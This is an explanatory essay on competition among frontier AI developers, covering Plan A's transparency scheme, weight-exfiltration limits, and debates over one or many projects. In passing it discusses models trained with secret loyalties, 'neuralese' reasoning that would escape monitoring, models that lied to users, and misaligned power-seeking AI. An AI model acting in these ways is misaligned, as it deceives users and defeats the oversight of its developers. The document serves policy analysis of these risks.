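# Developing advanced AI across many companies and countries, and whether open research prevents a single winner

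## How a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

A handful of companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI systems. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how many such developers there should be, in how many countries, and how much they should reveal about their methods. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI has winner-take-all dynamics, in which a small early lead brings most of the profit, military advantage or political power. If it does, being a few months ahead matters enormously. Otherwise, AI may end up more like the car industry, where many makers have stayed in business for decades and none dominates the others.

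### What a developer owns and what a rival can copy

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training begins with a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds it batches of text, code and images, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the outputs. Later stages reward the system for solving problems and for behaving as the developer wants. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers sell access to their models over the internet. They also use the models themselves, often for months before release (Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025), so the most capable model in existence may not yet be on sale.

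Besides weights, a developer needs compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI) and algorithmic secrets (unpublished training methods, architectures and code). A rival can copy some of these far more easily than others.

Rivals can't copy compute, so they have to buy or build it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and adds that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. A model's weights are a computer file, and a thief who gets it has the model's full capability without paying for the training. The thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, and couldn't learn from the file how to build the next model. Algorithmic secrets include that knowledge, and employees who know them can take them to a rival. In June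 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind most language models, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and build on, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Releasing weights is different from publishing research, though people often confuse the two. Someone who downloads a model can use and modify it without learning what data or methods went into it. A developer could also publish its methods while keeping the weights private.

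As of December 2026, the leading AI developers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all American. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that the three companies released within a ten-day period in November: Claude Fable 5.2, the rest of the Gemini 4 family, and GPT-6.2 Astra. xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Meta are the other large American developers. In China, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same ten days, and Baidu also builds large models.

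### What there is to win

People in the AI industry often talk about winning but seldom say what they mean by it. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, from October 2026, noted that none of the four developers had defined the term in a filing, and that leading a public benchmark is not the same as earning revenue. There are at least three prizes, and they go to different kinds of winner.

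The largest commercial gains go to a firm that takes most of the market. Forethought thinks frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive but serving each additional customer costs little, so the firm with the most customers can spread the training cost over more of them than its rivals can.

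A lead in AI could give one state weapons that its rivals cannot counter. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper from the American policy research institute RAND, lists this danger first. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The paper's example is a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that it allows what RAND told the US Senate could be a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind. RAND also describes a slower route, in which militaries adopt AGI at scale and the balance between them shifts without any single decisive weapon.

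A lead in AI could let a small group take control of a country, possibly its own. Forethought argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems that replaced those people and obeyed one leader would remove this check. A developer's chief executive might also train a model to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person, which could then pass from one generation of models to the next until it reached military systems. All of these scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, and most also require armed forces and governments to use such systems.

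A firm can succeed commercially without gaining either of the other kinds of dominance, as Anthropic did in 2026. In February it closed a $30 billion funding round on about $14 billion of annual revenue, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). That month it also refused to remove bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a Pentagon contract. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most capable public model three days after launch. AI Central reports that customers worldwide went without it for 19 days. Anthropic's commercial success did not give it political control, because the government could still force it to withdraw its best public model.

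A state could also gain a crushing military advantage without any company dominating its market, by buying from several competing domestic suppliers. A coup requires neither a monopoly nor superiority over foreign armies. Forethought holds that the risk of a coup is much higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several similarly capable companies, because an executive or a head of state could exploit the position they already have. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The risk therefore depends on who can use the models as well as on how many companies develop them. If ten companies each allowed only their chief executive to use their strongest model without restrictions, only ten people would have that power.

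Gaining one kind of power can make it easier to gain another. In Forethought's worst case, a group seizes power in the country that leads in AI, then uses that lead against everyone else.

### How a lead might compound

In most industries a head start fades as others learn from the leader. In AI, a lead could last because of a feedback loop that involves both research and money.

AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems, so a developer with a better model gets more and better research out of it and builds the next improved model sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says the company has not reached it. Partial automation also has an effect. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, as of May 2026 Claude had written over 80% of the code that Anthropic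 merged into its codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

Volume of code is an indirect measure, since a team can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that the main cause was AI's growing ability to build the next generation. The extreme case, in which AI research is automated and progress feeds on itself, is usually called an intelligence explosion.

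Money can also widen a lead. A better model earns more, the revenue attracts investment, and both pay for compute, which is used to train a better model and run more copies of it as researchers. Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion in February 2026 and, according to Fortune (2026), almost $1 trillion by June. But investment also depends on what investors expect. OpenAI spent $8 billion more than it took in during 2025, then raised $110 billion in one round. As long as backers think a company might still catch up, it can buy chips before it has earned the money for them, which makes it harder for the leader to pull away.

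When AI speeds up AI research, the gap in capability between developers can grow even if they all speed up equally. If one developer is three months behind another on the same path and progress becomes four times as fast for both, the follower is still three months behind, but those three months now hold what used to be a year of progress. The gap can also grow because the leader speeds up more. If the leader's better model doubles the leader's research pace, while the follower's weaker model raises the follower's pace by only half, then over the next year the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower makes 18. The original gap of three months' work becomes nine. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument for lasting dominance needs either a large speed-up for everybody or a research advantage that the leader can keep to itself.

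According to Forethought, a leader could also protect its position by buying up more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects. Forethought expects leaders to hold back their most powerful capabilities, partly for good safety reasons, which would always leave outsiders working with older tools.

Copying works against a lasting lead. If rivals can learn the leader's methods within weeks, through publication, theft or hiring, the research half of the loop speeds up all of them, and the leader's only remaining advantage is its compute. The lead can compound if the methods stay secret.

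### Why the fear of losing cuts into safety work

Safety work takes time, staff and compute. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can delay its release, and withholding one that looks dangerous means losing revenue. The developer bears these losses alone, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower chance of catastrophe. That benefit may be small if a careless rival releases a comparable system a month later. It can therefore make sense for each developer to cut its precautions, even when all of them would prefer that nobody did.

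If a developer that comes second can still run a profitable business, a delay of a few months for safety is only a nuisance, but if coming second means losing everything, almost no precaution will seem worth the delay. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that competition could lead projects to neglect safety, and could make it harder to slow down between human-level and superhuman AI, when a pause would be most valuable.

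Those inside the race accept much of this. Amodei writes of a commercial "race to the bottom". His plan for slowing down has three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but concludes that a company that is currently winning should not set the pace.

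Competition can also push towards safety. Forethought notes that rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an example from recruitment. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, and even if it is accurate, it covers only practices that a job candidate can see from outside, not shortcuts inside an unreleased model. Amodei also concedes that this "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

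Between states, the same fear can do damage whether or not it is justified. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and added that there would probably be no second place. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider an all-out race driven by that expectation a serious security risk for the United States. Such a race could also end in sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a doctrine under which superpowers would disable a rival's AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage.

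### Few or many developers, secret or open research

The number of frontier developers and the openness of their research can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Mostly secret research | Mostly open research |
|---|---|---|
| **Few developers** | A US "Manhattan Project" for AI (proposed) | One Western project with transparency built in (a design option) |
| **Many developers** | The field in December 2026 (real) | Plan A (proposed) |

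The name in the top left comes from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. A US congressional commission has called for an AI equivalent, and Forethought thinks governments might merge projects to pool compute or to keep powerful systems away from terrorists and rival states.

The combination of few developers and open research is the hardest to find an advocate for. Forethought suggests that a single project could be broadly transparent to outsiders about its capabilities and risk analyses. That would reveal less than publishing how the systems are trained, and Forethought doubts how long such checks would last, because a project with no competitors could go back on them.

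Several developers are building advanced AI today, and they keep most of their research secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the projects in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox as "hoarding their secrets" for competitive reasons. Companies publish a good deal of safety research, and some release model weights, but they mostly don't publish the training methods that make a frontier model better than the last one.

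Kokotajlo is also an author of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance together. He told Axios' *First look* that they would be open about "everything but the model weights".

Adding developers (moving down the table) and publishing more research (moving across it) can have opposite effects on the race. An extra developer is one more competitor, which may intensify the race. Publication makes being first less valuable, since others can use what the leader found, but it also adds competitors by helping developers who are behind reach the frontier. The table doesn't cover a halt to frontier research, because a halt would leave no frontier developers to count and no new methods to publish or hide.

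## The case for many developers who publish their research

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026, is the fullest proposal for combining many developers with open research. The forecasting group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) and the race ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a scenario of what the group thinks should happen instead.

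In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. As a result, companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030, after dozens of them around the world have had the chance to catch up with the leaders. The group says it recommends Plan A but doesn't expect governments to follow it. The effects in the scenario are the group's predictions of what would happen if they did.

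The six authors don't expect the winner of today's race to be far ahead, but they think even a short lead could be decisive. For some months, a tiny group would control the only superintelligent systems, which could give them ways to take over the world. The authors also don't expect the leader to slow down voluntarily.

### Four principles and a moving ceiling

In a late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo summed up the plan as four principles. The first is to buy time. Governments would ban intelligence explosions, and AI would keep improving at roughly its historic annual pace. The second is total research transparency. Developers would publish almost everything about how they train their systems, but customers' conversations would stay private.

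The third principle is to diffuse AI broadly, so that many companies in many countries have similarly good systems and the public isn't far behind them. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last. He thinks they are doing the opposite, which widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else knows about.

The last principle is to keep progress reversible. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, they could race much faster than before it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about a hundredfold under the deal by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. Plan A proposes destroying the chips that countries have added since the deal if it breaks down.

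Kokotajlo says the first two principles achieve the third. If nobody has an intelligence explosion and everyone can read how the best systems work, other companies and countries will catch up without governments needing to break up the leading companies or pick new ones to support.

The two governments would gain time by limiting how capable new models could be. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some writing to the scenario but isn't a listed author, describes this limit as a "moving capabilities ceiling" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Both countries would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train models and sell access to them, but in data centres that both governments could monitor. The ceiling would rise until the mid-2030s, then stop at about the level of the most gifted people. Researchers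 would use models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Suppose one company reaches the ceiling a year before its nearest rival, and the governments leave the ceiling in place for 18 months. The leader can make its models cheaper and sell more of them, but it can't train a more capable one. The rival, which has the leader's published methods, reaches the ceiling within the year, so both companies are ready when it rises. If the governments raised the ceiling as soon as the leader reached it, the rival might never catch up. Parallel scaling therefore depends on governments being willing to hold the leader back until the followers catch up.

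Even then, the leader would have more customers, money and chips. The ceiling would stop the extra compute from producing a more capable model, but the leader could still run many more copies of its models than anyone else.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going even slower. International agreements tend to break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. He also cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous systems cheaper to train, until nobody could police the work by watching large data centres. He also worries about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced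 AI might help to prevent. He concludes that the two countries should aim to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

### How the research would become public

Transparency under Plan A must meet three conditions. The American and Chinese governments must each be able to check how the other uses its compute without having to trust it. Model weights must be secure even against a hostile state, because a leak would speed up covert projects (AI development that governments hide from the agreement's inspectors) and help people who want to misuse AI. The public must also keep its access to the best models, since people learn much more from using a model than from reading a description of it.

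The plan would meet these conditions by separating research from customer service. Inference data centres would run finished models for customers, including chatbots and most AI agents, and each model would need approval. Anyone could send in a request, but only verified model outputs could leave, so the weights would stay inside.

Research data centres would host all the training runs and experiments a developer needs to produce new weights. They are the more dangerous kind, because an intelligence explosion could start in them. Each would be a campus where several companies owned and ran their own facilities. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that every company logged what its computers did.

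The logs would go into two databases. An opaque internal database would hold the weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and some of the settings used in training. No one could look inside it, not even employees of the company that trained the model. A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out as they work. Researchers on the campus could read it directly, but people elsewhere couldn't.

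A third database would be open to everyone and would record all the information that entered or left the campus. For example, an academic could ask an AI on the campus to search the transparent internal database and write her a short report on whether a company had begun a certain line of research. When the report left the campus, a copy would appear in the public database, where competitors, journalists and foreign governments could read it. Anything in the transparent internal database could become public this way if someone asked for it.

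Members of the public could also buy compute on the campus and get the same access as the companies' own researchers. They could follow a training run as it happened or experiment on a partly trained model. This would go much further than publishing papers. A university group could study the frontier model without owning the hardware to train one or receiving the weights.

Customers' privacy would depend on what they used AI for. AI systems that do AI research would run only on the research campuses, under the tightest controls. Inference data centres would keep records when customers used AI to build robots or chip-making equipment, or for research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. Guards would physically carry those records to the research campuses for safety researchers to study. Most other customers could use AI without the data centre keeping a record, but this full privacy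 would be available only for models behind the frontier.

### What 1 megabyte a second would protect

Even with the weights in an opaque database, a thief might try to hide them in files that look harmless, so the plan would also limit the data leaving a research campus to about 1 megabyte a second. People who wanted to take information out would bid for space in a continuous auction, and anyone could read a free copy of whatever they took.

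A limit of 1 megabyte a second would do almost nothing to keep ideas in, because one megabyte holds about as much plain text as a long novel. A research paper or the code for a new training method could leave in seconds. Model weights are much bigger. At that rate, about 31.5 terabytes could leave in a year.

Alexander writes that removing a model's weights over the network would take decades, but the limit on connection speed alone doesn't guarantee that. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief who could use the whole connection would remove those weights in 23 days. For the theft to take twenty years at full speed, the model would have to be about 300 times as large, or about 630 terabytes.

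His figure makes more sense if a thief could use only a tiny part of the connection, since removing 2 terabytes over 20 years would use about 0.3% of its capacity. A thief might well struggle to get more, because they would have to outbid other users and disguise the weights in files that anyone could inspect. In that case, the auction and the public record would matter as much as the speed limit.

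The limit also covers only one route by which the weights could leave. Companies would have to send finished weights to the inference data centres over a much faster connection, because the files are so large. The weights would need separate security on that connection and after they arrived.

### Three less open alternatives

Filtered transparency is one of three arrangements the authors compared with total research transparency. Researchers would work inside a physical security boundary with auditors from both countries. The auditors would write reports on what the developers were doing, and both sides would approve what information left the site. Depending on how much was redacted, the result could range from nearly total transparency to the public learning very little. Researchers could still go home, and the authors expect most leaks of algorithms to come from what researchers remember.

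Algorithmic security would close that route by forbidding researchers and auditors from leaving or sending out any information. Even an approved report might contain hidden data. The two governments would have to trust the auditors they sent inside, because too little information would come out for anyone else to oversee the work.

The remaining option, Plan S, is to ban AI research that uses large amounts of compute. Inspectors could enforce it without looking at anyone's algorithms, since there would be no large research projects to examine.

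| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Shutdown (Plan S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What could leave the research site** | Nearly all research; weights only to inference data centres | Approved reports, researchers, and weights for inference | Weights for inference only | No large-scale research |
| **New training runs** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Public debate about safety cases** | Very well informed | Depends on redactions | Uninformed | No new safety cases needed |
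| **Could methods stay secret from a determined state?** | No | Partly | Maybe | No new methods to protect |
| **Algorithmic progress that leaks (authors' rough guess)** | About 67% | About 47% | About 14% | No estimate |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper recommends total transparency mainly because outsiders could find mistakes in these arguments.

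They don't claim to be security experts, and they would like specialists to replace their leak estimates with more detailed ones that also cover how quickly the algorithms would spread. Their leak estimate under total transparency is below 100% partly because some progress comes from huge datasets, which are harder to pass on than a new architecture. By these guesses, filtered transparency would reduce leaks by only 20 percentage points and hide much of what the public could see, while reducing leaks to 14% would require confining the researchers.

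Secrecy already fails quite often. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. A purpose-built site with no outside connection would be much harder to enter, but the break-in supports the authors' view that keeping methods secret from a capable state would be extremely difficult. Some of what total transparency would give away may therefore leak anyway.

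The 67% estimate also weakens the claim that followers would naturally catch up. If a third of algorithmic progress doesn't spread even when research is public, honest competitors will have trouble copying it too. They would have to redo that work or pay for access to the leader's systems on the campus.

### Why a shared discovery may not be worth racing for

One argument for publishing AI research starts from the claim that algorithmic secrets are AI companies' main advantage over their competitors today. If so, each company has a strong incentive to find better methods first. If everyone could see a discovery as soon as someone made it, the company that paid for the research would have to share the benefit and would have less reason to cut corners on safety to make the discovery first.

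Their example is research that could make AI systems' reasoning unreadable. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so researchers can check it for signs of cheating or dangerous plans. A model might become more capable if it reasoned in its own internal numbers instead, called "neuralese", but then nobody could check its reasoning by reading it. Many AI researchers think this would be a real loss, but each company still has a reason to work on neuralese because it fears a competitor will get there first.

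Under total research transparency, a company could see whether any competitor was seriously working on neuralese. If none was, it wouldn't need its own neuralese project to guard against falling behind. It would also have little reason to develop the technique, since doing so would make its models harder to monitor and competitors could immediately copy any gains.

Filtered transparency would restore the incentive. If only government auditors could see the work, a company might keep its advantage for some time, and it would have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safer than it sounded.

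METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about neuralese for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. All four said they didn't use such architectures, according to *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Their competitors have to trust those answers, and a company can honestly say it doesn't use neuralese while it studies whether it could.

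The incentive argument works best for discoveries that others can copy quickly. A company that makes a breakthrough understands it first and may already have the chips to exploit it, so it could win customers in the weeks before competitors catch up. Some methods also work only with a very large cluster or a particular dataset, so most competitors could make little use of them even if they were published. How much of the incentive to race would remain after publication depends on how long copying takes and what the leader can gain in the meantime. Researchers can use formal models of races to test this.

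Besides relying on the incentive argument, Plan A would have both governments directly limit the pace of algorithmic progress and try to get most improvements from larger training runs instead of new methods. That would also reduce what covert projects could learn from published research, since improvements that come from more chips don't help a project that lacks them. The governments would regulate compute as well, so companies couldn't simply move their race from algorithms to chips.

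### Letting outsiders check the work

Someone has to decide when to raise the ceiling, which algorithms to forbid and whether a safety case is convincing. If research stays secret, government officials will have to make these decisions with advice from the companies they regulate, because few other experts will have seen the evidence. Officials could show it to competing companies, which would gladly point out each other's mistakes but would still share an interest in avoiding strict rules for the whole industry. Publishing the evidence would let academics, nonprofits and courts judge it too.

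Cotra, who works at METR, describes how hard it is to investigate AI companies from outside. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes. It could ask about known concerns such as neuralese, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and see what turned up. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. Other researchers raised a series of points the team hadn't considered once it was allowed to talk to them.

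With total transparency, outsiders wouldn't need to know in advance what to look for. They could also check directly whether a company was following a rule. Cotra thinks this would make regulation much simpler, because governments wouldn't have to foresee every loophole. If a company followed a rule's wording but defeated its purpose, its competitors would notice and could object.

The AI Futures Project expects public logs to deter cheating for a similar reason. A company that wanted to hide an illegal training run might predict what a small, overstretched team of auditors would check, but it would have much more trouble predicting what thousands of strangers might search for. Public records of training would also make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty.

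More people could also work on safety. In 2026, most people with the skills for alignment research (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) work outside the leading companies and can't study the newest models in depth. Under Plan A, they could buy compute and run their own experiments.

The policy analyst Séb Krier has objected that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that a slower pace would give companies and governments more time to learn from mistakes, and that independent researchers would see evidence that companies now keep to themselves. More people would learn from each error, but the two governments would still have to agree before changing course, which could be slow.

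Some people who are at least as worried about superintelligence want to restrict publication instead. AI Futures Project members took part in an online discussion of the scenario, where one reader argued that controlling giant data centres won't be enough if someone publishes an algorithm that can run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, much as the United States has done with nuclear weapons and some radar technology. The United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. The main purpose would be to slow research.

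Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The AI Futures Project's side added that limits on speech would damage public understanding of AI risks and safety cases. But it was open to stricter rules, given enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

Much of this dispute depends on how likely it is that superhuman AI can be built with little compute. The AI Futures Project expects compute to remain essential, in which case publishing algorithms is a manageable risk. If that expectation is wrong, total transparency could give everyone a dangerous method at once, and the fourth principle wouldn't help, because governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm.

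### What the plan would cost, and its chances

The scenario includes open research even though it would help covert projects, on the view that bad regulation is the greater danger. In one branch, a covert project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while AI research in the open uses the equivalent of roughly 100 million. The covert project could read most of the new algorithms, but it would have about one two-hundredth of the compute to use them. This comparison is much less reassuring if researchers find methods that need far fewer chips.

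Openness could also encourage safety theatre, in which companies do research that makes them look responsible and avoid studies that might embarrass them. A company might not test whether its model deceives people if it had to publish the results. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the results. Total transparency would partly correct this, since outsiders could buy compute and run the embarrassing tests themselves. But they would need to know which tests to run, and a company's own staff may know best where its models go wrong.

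The companies with the most to lose would probably oppose the plan. Cotra writes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop.

The authors also expect resistance from much of the US executive branch, because governments rarely want to show their rivals anything useful. In September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Hashim and colleagues reported that President Trump responded by saying there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. A company that supports a slowdown may still refuse to publish its methods.

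A government that came to see AI as an emergency might take over the companies instead of opening up their research. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement considered this a major gap in the scenario, doubting that any president who believed superintelligence was near, and as dangerous as the authors think, would leave it in private hands. The reader noted that American law already gives the government ways to intervene.

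The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to 80,000 Hours, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. If the race continues as it is, he thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI.

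## The case for one joint project or for a halt

Plan A would slow the race while letting more developers catch up. Other people who fear the race want fewer developers. Some want governments to merge the leading projects into one, which would have no domestic competitor. Others want to stop frontier research everywhere until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

### One Western project or several

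Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared one Western AI project with several in 2024. They define centralising as merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, and they treat "Western" as more or less "American". They think centralising would probably reduce racing between Western companies and concentrate power. They couldn't tell whether it would ease a race with China or make theft less likely.

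A single project would have no Western competitor, although teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could also restrain several companies, so the gain from merging them might be modest. Pooling compute might give the United States a bigger lead over China, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous point without falling behind. But China's response is harder to predict. It might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to hold the United States back. American leaders who had promised voters that the project would beat China might also find it hard to pause, even if they had time to.

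A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help defending them, but it would also attract more determined spies, perhaps sooner. A commenter on the Forethought article pointed out that spies who face several projects need to succeed only once. If they had a 50% chance against one project, or a 33% chance against each of three because their effort was divided, their chance of stealing at least one of the three models would be 70%. The commenter made up these numbers, and the calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent and that any of the models is worth stealing. One of the article's authors replied that security only has to be good enough, and expected that the US government could protect between two and five projects against state hackers.

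Another commenter objected to part of Forethought's reasoning, that a merged project would have more resources, therefore better models, and therefore more thieves. This compares a strong model with weaker ones on the same date. The commenter would compare projects when they reach the same capability and count an earlier arrival as a separate drawback. On that basis, a model is equally worth stealing whoever built it, and the merged project would probably guard it better. Forethought conceded some confusion but maintained its position. It thinks China would take a merger as a sign that the United States considered AI decisive, and would try harder to steal a model of the same capability.

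Whether bureaucracy counts against a merged project also depends on how one views delay. Hadshar and Davidson list bureaucracy as a reason why a merged project might fail to extend the American lead. A commenter thought the resulting delay was the most important argument for centralising, because it would give safety researchers more time to work.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single joint project would concentrate power. When there are several projects, each company's rivals have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, such as training a secret loyalty into a model, but a single project would have no such rivals. It would also work more closely with the US government, because a president could give one project more attention than each of several, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

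Competition also pushes companies to sell good products quickly and cheaply. A single project could charge high prices for an older model and keep its best one for itself. One commenter wondered whether five equally advanced companies might also keep their best models to themselves, because price competition would eliminate the profit from selling them. The authors thought this unlikely because any of the five could start selling, and the commenter came to agree.

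Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably bad because it concentrates power, but they are very unsure. Their conclusion depends heavily on an estimate, stated only in passing, that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 50% might accept a good deal of concentrated power in return for a modest reduction in the risk. One of the two later became more worried about racing, and wrote in the comments that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

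Some supporters of a merger think it will happen anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. To keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, they suggest making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. Plan A instead calls for publishing the research and guarding the weights.

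### Each project as a draw from an urn

The most detailed reply to Forethought compares building AGI to drawing from an urn of possible AI systems, some aligned and some misaligned. Each project that builds AGI draws one system and can't be sure which kind it has. With more projects drawing, the chance that at least one gets a misaligned system rises, even if nobody is racing or cutting corners.

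If each project independently has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10% with two projects and about 26% with six.

The argument also assumes that a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could undo. The commenter thinks this is true because attacking is easier than defending. People are easy to kill and extort, and engineered pandemics look easier to start than to stop. An aligned system may therefore help very little if someone else builds a misaligned one three months later. The commenter would prefer a single controlled process in which researchers inspect each system, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and build another only when they are confident about it.

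One author answered that a single responsible company might make the other projects safer. It could find a reliable alignment method and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would give every other developer reason to be more careful. More projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved it, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. A misaligned system might also do less damage if it faced several powerful aligned ones. But the author accepted that having many projects could easily become the worse option once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

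The commenter doubted that companies would give their competitors anything so valuable. By the time the two discussed the subject again in 2025, several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and many customers, including the commenter, had switched to those models because they were more capable. The author agreed that this was a small reason to expect less from consumer pressure.

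Openness matters on both sides of this exchange. If developers had to publish their research, a good alignment method would reach everyone, even if its developer would not have chosen to share it. But more developers could also reach the frontier, which would add draws. The number of projects is only a rough guide to the number of independent draws, because one developer trains many models, and several developers who use the same published method may all make the same mistake. In that case, six projects would still be riskier than one, but by much less than the calculation above suggests.

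### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher Will MacAskill is more favourable to a single project if several governments control it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively calls this the best feasible option and drafts a treaty for it. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that began building a global satellite communications network in the 1960s.

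The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, half of it split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. It would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI.

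Voting power would depend on ownership, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Major decisions would include what values to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

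That limit may be weaker than it looks. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the shares that countries held, the American share would rise to about 68%, above two-thirds. Only the need for the other founders' agreement would then constrain the United States.

Voting rules would also do little to constrain the United States if it could seize the data centres. Half of them would therefore be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

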